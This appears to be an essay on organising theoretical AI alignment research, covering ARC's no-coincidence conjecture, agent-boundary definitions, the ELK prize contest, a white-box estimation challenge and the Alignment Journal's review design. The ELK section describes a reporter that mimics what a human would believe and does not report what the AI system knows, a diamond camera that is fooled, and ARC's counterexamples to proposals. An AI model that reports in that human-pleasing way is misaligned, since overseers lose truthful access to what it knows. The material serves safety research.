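It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 0s and 1s so that you can always recover the input from the output. For a circuit that works on 30 bits, just over a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The coincidence is that none do, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. (For 3n bits and n zeros, the probability is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ.) Yet a circuit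 that flips every bit has this property, and its structure explains why, since it always turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

ARC conjectures that a computer can check an explanation of this kind for every such circuit. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint, accepts every circuit with the coincidence when given some fairly short hint, and rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the hint. "Fast" and "fairly short" mean that the program's running time and the hint's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The program may wrongly accept a few circuits, so a hint can be weaker than a proof.

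ARC cares about neural networks more than circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. In their version, the coincidence is that no input from a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. If a network gave almost the same output for every input, and one output wasn't all negative, the others wouldn't be either.

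Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs become nearly independent in deep networks, provided that the function each neuron applies to its total input is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh qualifies, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, qualifies only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true for these networks, but other researchers now have a setting in which to study it.

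### The boundary between an agent and its environment

A more open-ended problem is what separates an agent from its environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter avoided it in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, by defining the agent as separate from its environment. The two exchange only observations, rewards and actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such an agent can't understand that its own thinking happens on a machine in the world, so it might drop an anvil on that machine without expecting its thinking to stop.

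Real agents have no built-in boundary. Suppose a program runs on a server, keeps its notes on a separate disk, and controls a robot arm that can reach both. The agent might be the program alone, everything the program controls, or everything it needs to keep running, including the power supply. A statistical definition might instead draw the boundary wherever the inside and outside are independent given the boundary's state. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but a sealed flask of gas may also satisfy it.

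Researchers may also want the definition for different purposes. One may want to predict which parts of the world an AI system would protect from interference, and another may want to know where in a network to look for goals. They could accept the same theorems and still choose different boundaries.

### Comparing the two problems

| Feature | No-coincidence conjecture | Boundary of an agent |
|---|---|---|
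| Fixed statement | Yes, though ARC would revise it if someone found a trivial solution | No |
| Cheap checking | For partial results, but probably not for the conjecture itself | Only for what follows from a proposed definition |
| Separable pieces | Some, such as other kinds of circuit or network | Few, apart from testing definitions on examples |
| Visible measure of progress | No | No |
| Shared background | Theoretical computer science | Several schools with different aims |

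Even a precise conjecture can be very hard to settle. ARC thinks that its conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Disproving it would also be hard. If the 99 percent were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement about short proofs that most computer scientists think is false. ARC's version is weaker and follows from NP = coNP, so disproving it would also prove that NP is not coNP, and hence that P is not NP, which Vinay Deolalikar tried and failed to prove in 2010.

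Volunteers can still find flaws in a conjecture's statement, solve simpler cases, or show what follows under extra assumptions. An open forum suits this work because a useful remark may be short and come from anyone with the right training. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one LessWrong reader asked whether "random circuits" should exclude those with the coincidence, and ARC's author agreed that this would be slightly more natural. Another reader found the 99 percent threshold arbitrary, and the author admitted it was a "kind-of lazy way" to avoid complications. One reader's idea for strengthening the conjecture became a separate post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Others argued that the general principle is false, because many mathematical facts may have no explanation shorter than a long calculation. A wiki could collect the results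 of these discussions, and a theoretical computer science conference could review the longer proofs.

An open thread would help less with defining the boundary of an agent. It would be better to start with a small workshop where members of several schools of thought could explain to one another what they need a definition for. They could then put the rival definitions on a public wiki like the nLab, with examples that each one handles well or badly. Anyone could add a counterexample without deciding which definition is best.

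### The latent knowledge prizes

In early 2022, ARC tried to turn a vaguer problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), into something like a game. ELK means getting an AI system to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI system that guards a diamond predicts what a camera will show. A thief might put a screen in front of the camera, and the system might know this even though the video looks normal. ARC wants to train a "reporter" to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there. But people can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that simulates what a person watching the video would believe, so the training may produce either.

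The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had listed so far, even if it didn't solve the whole problem. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC could publish a counterexample to it, which later entries also had to handle. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest partly because it required a single "move and counter-move" instead of progress on ill-defined goals.

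For example, some entrants noticed that two scenes can look identical on camera even when the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. An honest reporter answers differently in the two cases, while one that simulates a person doesn't, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that generates all the situations a person would consider possible and chooses one using the system's internal state as a source of randomness, so that its answers vary but don't reflect what actually happened.

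In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. Nobody won a $50,000 prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

The organisers were surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entries were more alike than the organisers had expected. Anyone could enter, but entrants sent their proposals privately to ARC and couldn't build on one another's work as Polymath participants did, which may have contributed to the repetition. ARC did at least learn from it which ideas occur to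 people independently.

Checking entries also took a lot of work because, although the game had fairly clear rules, proposals and counterexamples were still written in ordinary language. ARC admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. One entrant complained that the counterexample ARC had matched to their proposal didn't apply. An organiser accepted that ARC might have misunderstood and asked for a more precise version, but found that it still left out details that could change the outcome.

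The contest did produce an unusually careful division of credit. In a comment on the first results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one prizewinner asked ARC to give 25 percent of the prize to Scott Viteri. The winner estimated that without an earlier comment by Viteri, they would have been half as likely to have their idea. They calculated his share using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, so the average is a quarter.

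Prizes don't necessarily keep a community going. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. LessWrong's page on the prize lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as obstacles.

### A contest with an automatic score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later found a problem with a measure of progress. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes that year's conceptual and theoretical progress as the fastest its author had seen since 2022, and attributes most of it to the more specific goal of predicting a neural network's outputs from its internal structure more accurately than by running it on random inputs.

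In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned part of this goal into a public competition with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that each contestant writes a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the network's average output. AIcrowd automatically scores the programs by their error and the amount of computation they use, and bases the final ranking on networks the contestants haven't seen. The last phase offered $100,000 in prizes.

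The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge has nearly all the features of a successful mathematics project, but its scoring had to be protected from cheating. ARC warned from the start that contestants could trick the software that counts their computation. The rules in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) prohibit any computation outside that software, which contestants could previously do for a penalty.

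A program can also score well without adding much to anyone's understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore offers separate prizes, awarded at its discretion, for the method that most improves understanding (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026). Contestants may use AI freely, but must say so if they haven't checked its explanation of how their code works. One contestant helped others learn from the results by compiling *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) from people's write-ups, with help from AI.

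The competition uses random networks, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has to extend its methods to trained ones. Other parts of its research have no score. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the estimation work as "extremely parallelizable", because academics can each take a type of system they know well. But it also says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it wants. ARC also hopes to detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet expressed this as a well-defined conjecture.

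ARC's experience suggests that some alignment problems can be reformulated to have the features that helped online mathematics, but that finding such a formulation may take years of research. A venue designed only for problems already in that form would leave out this research.

### Why MIRI did not copy MathOverflow

In 2014, MIRI's *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI* announced that only a fairly small group with relevant mathematical backgrounds could post on its planned forum. A LessWrong reader pointed out that MathOverflow, perhaps the most successful online mathematics forum, worked differently, and that MIRI should know exactly why it was departing from that model. MIRI replied that its forum's purpose differed in several ways, but did not list them.

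MathOverflow can admit almost anyone because it excludes questions without definite answers, and its users can usually recognise a good answer. Moderators of a forum for new definitions can't rely on either, so they have more reason to restrict posting. Other readers wanted a separate site because of LessWrong's mixed reputation, but this doesn't explain why posting should be restricted.

The case for restricting posts is therefore strong for open-ended work and weak for precise questions. LessWrong readers found unclear points in ARC's conjecture and didn't need anyone's approval to comment. A forum could now let anyone submit a Lean proof or a counterexample to a stated claim and check it automatically, while reviewing newcomers' other posts before publishing them.

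### When proofs become cheap

Participants in the 2014 discussion also disagreed about when to start using mathematics. One critic thought it wasteful to put numbers on ideas that don't work conceptually. Another reader replied that conceptual understanding comes from formal work. MIRI answered that progress moves back and forth between philosophy and mathematics. Hutter's equation for AIXI was a step towards mathematics, Yudkowsky's objections were a step back towards philosophy, and both were useful.

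AI is making the mathematical steps much faster. In 2025, Abram Demski used it to help with the details of a proof about updateless agents, and by late 2026 AI was proving major theorems. If a theorist can get a proof in an afternoon, the bottleneck will be choosing what to prove things about. Lean can't be used to make that choice, so a venue that rewards authors for theorems could end up publishing many correct results about bad definitions.

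The opposing view is that faster proofs also make it easier to reject bad definitions. Suppose a theorist has ten candidate definitions, nine of them bad, and needs three months to find the flaw in each bad one. Rejecting all nine takes more than two years. If AI cuts the time to a week each, rejecting them takes nine weeks.

An AI system that tried to trivialise each new definition might have found the problems with ARC's earlier conjectures sooner. Before settling on reversible circuits, ARC considered circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But a program could test for this on a few random inputs without a hint, and many random circuits give the same answer to every input anyway. An even earlier version, about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason.

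AI is already good at finding counterexamples. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refuted a hypothesis from a 2026 computer science conference paper, using a core idea that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro discovered. In July 2026, a counterexample found by AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one can reverse a map defined by polynomials. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that two well-known mathematicians had published supposed proofs of the conjecture that contained subtle errors. Testing a definition involves similar work to testing a conjecture, such as looking for an object that satisfies the definition but behaves in a way its author didn't intend.

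AI proofs are most useful for testing definitions when researchers agree on the test case. If AI proves that a flask of gas counts as an agent under some definition, nearly all researchers will reject or repair the definition. If it proves that a company counts as an agent, some will see a flaw and others will welcome the result. AI proofs will therefore probably shorten the list of candidate definitions without settling which of the best ones to use. AI may also become good at proposing definitions, but researchers will still have to agree on what they want a definition to do.

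## The Alignment Journal as a test of a new kind of venue

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a venue for theoretical alignment research, plan to pay reviewers hundreds of dollars per paper and to publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper next to the authors' abstract. When they announced the journal in 2026, Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expected the first submissions in April at the earliest. The editors began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is too new to have a track record, so the evidence comes from its rules and from a trial at a conference in 2025.

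### Who runs it and what they accept

The Alignment Journal's two managing editors are Jess Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, who used to work at Australia's national information technology laboratory. They handle operations, while eight senior editors decide scholarly questions. According to the journal's launch announcement, a senior editor usually recruits someone to lead the review of each paper, and the full board hears appeals. Seven senior researchers serve as advisers, and one of them can act as ombudsman for complaints about the editors.

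The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research. The senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford as well as people from independent alignment groups. This mix of funders and editors should make it harder to accuse the journal of approving its own institute's work, an accusation made over Mochizuki's proof.

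Papers must be correct, insightful and valuable. Correctness applies to arguments and methods as well as proofs. An insightful paper improves our understanding of intelligent systems, and it can do this by bringing together earlier work. A paper is valuable if at least a few people in the field would gain more from reading it now than from reading anything else.

The last criterion suits a divided field because it doesn't require a paper to matter to every school. But it may exclude few papers. In a school of eight people, almost any competent paper by one member could be the best thing for the other seven to read. The editors would then have to judge whether the school itself is worth supporting, a kind of question that reviewers in a preparadigmatic field can't settle.

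Papers must also make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A conceptual argument can qualify if it is "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will normally reject without review a paper that only reports findings from inside one neural network, but they might review a theorem about what such findings can establish.

The editors say they would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, where the author can explain the failure. MIRI's abandoned private research might have produced papers of this kind, and few editors elsewhere would have wanted them.

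### The founders' case against existing venues

In April 2026, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues explained the journal's design in *An Alignment Journal*. They think each kind of existing venue has its own faults.

| Existing venue | The founders' complaint |
|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Slow, expensive, conservative, and often unfamiliar with alignment research |
| Machine learning conferences | Too focused on short-term gains in performance, with rushed and weakly motivated reviewers |
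| Workshops | Poor filters for quality, expensive to attend, and no formal publication to help an author's career |
| Preprints and forums | Very fast, but with thorough expert review only for the most popular work |

Most of these complaints come without data, but figures from elsewhere partly support the one about conferences. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for that year's conference, or about four each. This is a lot of unpaid work, but it doesn't show that the reviews were careless or that payment would have improved them.

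The founders have better evidence that reviewers need to suit the paper, because they once matched reviewers to papers badly themselves. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe publishing nine papers from the first ILIAD conference on alignment theory. They randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months, which they called "silly".

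The claim that no other conference suits alignment research is too broad. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces a call for papers for a special track on alignment at the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large AI conference. The track may still suit theorists poorly, since the first topic listed is how to model human preferences. A count of good theoretical papers that conferences had rejected would help show whether theorists lack a suitable venue, but the founders don't provide one.

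Their complaint about forums contradicts what the founders of the Alignment Forum expected in 2018. In an encyclopaedia entry, Pablo (2022) quotes the founders' prediction that a forum would offer "much faster and more comprehensive" peer review than a journal. The review was certainly faster, but popular posts received thorough comments while the rest received none, which suggests that it was not more comprehensive.

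### How a paper goes through review

Authors must first post their paper under their own name on arXiv or one of four similar archives, so the journal can't hide their identity from reviewers. The founders think hiding it is hopeless now that AI can often guess who wrote a paper. The rule could also shut out some independent researchers. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that an archive doesn't allow, but it isn't clear what happens when arXiv's moderators reject a paper without giving a reason, as they have done to some alignment researchers.

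If a paper passes a first check, the Alignment Journal's editors list it publicly and anyone can volunteer to review it. The list is meant to attract reviewers who are already interested in the paper, as a forum post attracts interested readers. Other journals do something similar. For example, PeerJ's *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers* invites offers from readers but doesn't guarantee that an editor will accept them. Volunteers may be the author's allies or rivals, so the Alignment Journal's editors still have to check their expertise and choose a balanced group. They will also normally invite no more than one of the reviewers an author suggests.

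Reviewers then discuss the paper privately with the authors, who don't know who the reviewers are. Riedel and colleagues hope this will make the discussion more honest and protect junior reviewers from retaliation, much as private drafts do. The editors normally publish the reviewers' names if they accept the paper. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, though the authors may publish the discussion.

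This arrangement gives reviewers a reason to be too strict, because their names will be attached to bad papers they recommend but not to good papers they block. The founders admit that an anonymous reviewer could still block a good paper unfairly. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar work, where a cautious reviewer can easily find something to doubt. Publishing one list of all the year's reviewers, without linking them to papers, would give them credit without creating this bias.

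The published version is permanent, and the authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. Academics respect such publications more, and readers know which version to cite. But to get a review from a new journal, an author has to give up the chance to publish in a better-known venue. The editors partly address this by considering papers that substantially extend earlier conference papers. New theorems may be enough, but adding proofs that the conference version left out is not.

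In 2025, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel considered letting authors easily update published papers, and reviewing a paper again if it turned out to be flawed or unusually important. A second review would suit a field where nobody can tell at first whether a definition will be useful. The later design includes awards that editors can give in hindsight, such as paper of the year, but these only help papers that are already doing well.

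### What reviewers would earn

The Alignment Journal's founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible formula in their design for the journal, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. The editor doubles this base pay for an excellent review. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the published account of the paper.

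For a 20-page paper, the base pay is $100 + 20 × $20 = $500.

| Review of a 20-page paper | Base pay | Excellent rating | Speed | Published account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, after four weeks | $500 | – | – | – | $500 |
| Standard, after three weeks | $500 | – | $100 | – | $600 |
| Excellent, after two weeks, with the published account | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |

One reviewer of the last kind and two who earn $600 each would cost $2,700, close to the average of $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical research paper in the United States, including salaries.

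The formula can reward speed over care, even though an excellent rating on this paper is worth five times as much as finishing a week earlier, because a reviewer can be sure of the speed bonus while the rating depends on the editor. Suppose a reviewer thinks an extra week on a difficult proof would raise the chance of an excellent rating by 15 percentage points. The extra week would add $75 to their expected pay from the rating but lose them $100 of the speed bonus.

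Whether $3,000 is good value also depends on what AI can do for less. The Alignment Journal's post on adapting to AI describes a trial in which all 22,977 papers that went to full review for AAAI's 2026 conference also received an AI review, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the largest advantages. The AI reviews were weaker on novelty and significance, and only 13.8 percent of reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation.

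AI has become much better at mathematics since then, which weakens the case for paying people to look for errors in proofs and strengthens the case for paying them to judge whether the proofs are about the right thing. The journal's founders will let authors and reviewers use AI freely, and may give reviewers a specialised AI report costing about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

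### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders tried paid review at ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. According to ILIAD's announcement, participants could propose and lead their own sessions, and the organisers planned to publish peer-reviewed proceedings. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing the published account.

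Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at $300 each, or about $850 a paper with the extra $100. If all the paid reviews were at least useful, an average of $300 means the editors rated half of them excellent. The organisers had meant this rating for "unusually excellent" reviews, so either the reviewers were very good or the editors were generous. A bonus that half of reviewers receive may do less to encourage exceptional effort.

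The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. Payment or the conference deadline may have encouraged the prompt reports. Everyone was eligible for payment, so the trial had no unpaid group for comparison. When the founders described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked their opinion of it.

The slow replies matter because a reviewer and an author often need several exchanges to find out whether an objection is right. The founders hope speed bonuses will help, but their sample formula rewards only the speed of the first report. They could instead hold back part of the payment until the discussion ends.

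### What the reviewers wrote

The reviewer's published account, which the founders call a "reviewer abstract", is meant to help someone decide whether to read the paper. The ODYSSEY instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of giving an overall verdict. Authors didn't have to endorse the abstract, but they could withdraw their paper if they couldn't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors. The founders had worried about conflict but found very little.

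One of the three examples they published is about Demski's second paper on updateless decision theory. In the paper's abstract, Demski says that the earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions and offers a new approach. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the more significant contribution might be a definition of a fair decision problem. Herrmann warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. This would tell a philosopher who rejects updateless theories which part of the paper might still be useful.

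Another reviewer called Dunbar and Aaronson's result on wide neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. The third example is a model of how general abilities might appear suddenly as AI systems grow. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why so many general-purpose circuits appear at once.

Like Castelnuovo's note on Enriques's proof, these accounts let readers use a paper without trusting its author's description of it. But the founders chose these examples to show the idea at its best. The editors also publish such accounts only for accepted papers, although a careful explanation of why an argument failed could save other people from trying it.

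### An earlier proposal

An alignment researcher had proposed a Journal of AI Alignment in an Alignment Forum post some years before. It would have had editors from each large research group and published signed reviews with every paper. Authors would have had to explain how their work would help align AI, and to assess in a separate document whether publishing it could be dangerous. The researcher also wanted at least one reviewer from a different part of the field.

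The Alignment Journal's founders keep the review discussion private and ask less of authors. In April, they had not yet decided how many reviewers each paper should have or how to combine them. The earlier plan included a reviewer from another part of the field, which would be worth copying.

Several people argued that a new journal would have too little prestige. One reported that some safety researchers dismissed papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, while others treated it as a place to send work that other venues had rejected. Another worried that a separate journal would isolate alignment from mainstream AI research and do little for academic careers.

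A third critic thought a journal might be worthwhile later if roughly two conditions were met. First, about three tenured professors at top universities who were strongly committed to alignment, and about three more with some 10,000 citations each, should all want to be editors. Second, there should be more than 20 great papers a year that the leading AI journals wouldn't publish, compared with about two at the time.

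The Alignment Journal's board comes fairly close to meeting the condition about editors. Nobody seems to have counted how many strong papers the field produces each year. If there are still only a few, the editors will have to publish weaker work or very little, and neither would earn the journal much prestige.

The researcher who proposed the earlier journal then suggested an alternative that would take fewer resources. Forum users could earn a token by reviewing someone else's post and spend it to have one of their own reviewed. This would have provided feedback without asking anyone to trust a new journal, but would have done little to convince academics or funders.

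### Objections to the new journal

Paying people can make them less willing to do something for its own sake. In an experiment in Israel, parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Reviewers might likewise stop working hard on papers that earn them little. Editors might rate their friends' reviews too highly, and outsiders might suspect researchers of sharing charitable money among themselves. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, though the founders plan to let them direct it to a charity.

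The founders acknowledge most of these risks and say they will adjust or abandon the payments if paying reviewers does harm. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a precedent, the Unjournal, which pays experts to review research in the social sciences. The objection about motivation seems weaker for a journal with no tradition of unpaid review to damage. The risk of favouritism is more serious in a small field, where editors will often know the reviewers they are rating.

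Paying for reviews is also hard to scale to large numbers of papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) reports that the machine learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives as many every 19 days. At that rate, TMLR would receive about 9,600 submissions a year, and reviewing them all at $3,000 each would cost $29 million. The Alignment Journal will be much smaller, but its editors will need to reject weak papers quickly to stay within any realistic budget.

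The founders seek prestige by recruiting respected academics, giving awards to the best papers, and meeting the formal requirements that universities expect. These steps are sensible, but they can't replace a few excellent papers that could have appeared elsewhere.

Another objection is that a journal might fix a paradigm too early. The editors say that their own expertise influences which topics they focus on, and that the range will widen as the board grows. Until then, a school of thought with no editor on the board is at a disadvantage. Authors can still post rejected papers on arXiv and the forums, so a rejection won't hide their work. The danger would be greater if funders began to use publication in the journal to decide which lines of research deserve money. The founders want to help funders identify the best research, so succeeding at that would increase the danger.

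Philosophical work is especially hard to referee. One alignment researcher argued that most of the key questions are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept speculative work that was not yet clear even to its author. Riedel replied that editors can review a subject well only if one of them knows it, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". But Riedel saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters.

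The journal's eventual scope is a compromise. It includes moral philosophy and decision theory, but the editors will reject essays that propose a research agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Someone still working out what separates an agent from its environment will probably need a workshop or a forum first, and the journal could be useful at the next stage. When a researcher asked about a paper comparing definitions of "agent" for the ODYSSEY proceedings, Riedel said the organisers would love to see one.

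### Results that would count for or against it

Speed will be the easiest part of the design to judge. Riedel's ambitious goal is to publish papers about a month after submission. If papers typically take two or three months, the journal will still be faster than the first ILIAD proceedings. If they take eight months, paying reviewers will have failed to fix the problem the founders complained about most.

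It will be harder to find out whether the payments improve reviews. The editors could offer a speed bonus to a random half of reviewers, but they will have few papers to test it on. Suppose half of the reviewers who aren't offered the bonus finish on time. With 30 reviewers in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting the bonus's effect only if it raised that share to about 85 percent. A smaller but still worthwhile improvement could go unnoticed for years.

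The reviewer abstracts would succeed if readers used them, for example by citing a caveat or repairing a weakness that a reviewer had pointed out. They could fail by becoming polite summaries, which is a real possibility when authors can withdraw their papers. The editors could check for this by asking a few outside experts to list the main weaknesses of some papers without seeing the reviewer abstracts, then counting how many of those weaknesses the abstracts mention.

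The most important evidence will take longer to appear. Strong evidence for the journal would be researchers from one school using papers it published from another, or researchers with good work choosing it over a leading conference. It would count against the journal if most of its authors and reviewers still came from the ILIAD conferences after three or four years, or if its editors burnt out as *Distill*'s did. If it published only correct theorems from a single school, it would meet its own standard of correctness but leave the field as divided as before.
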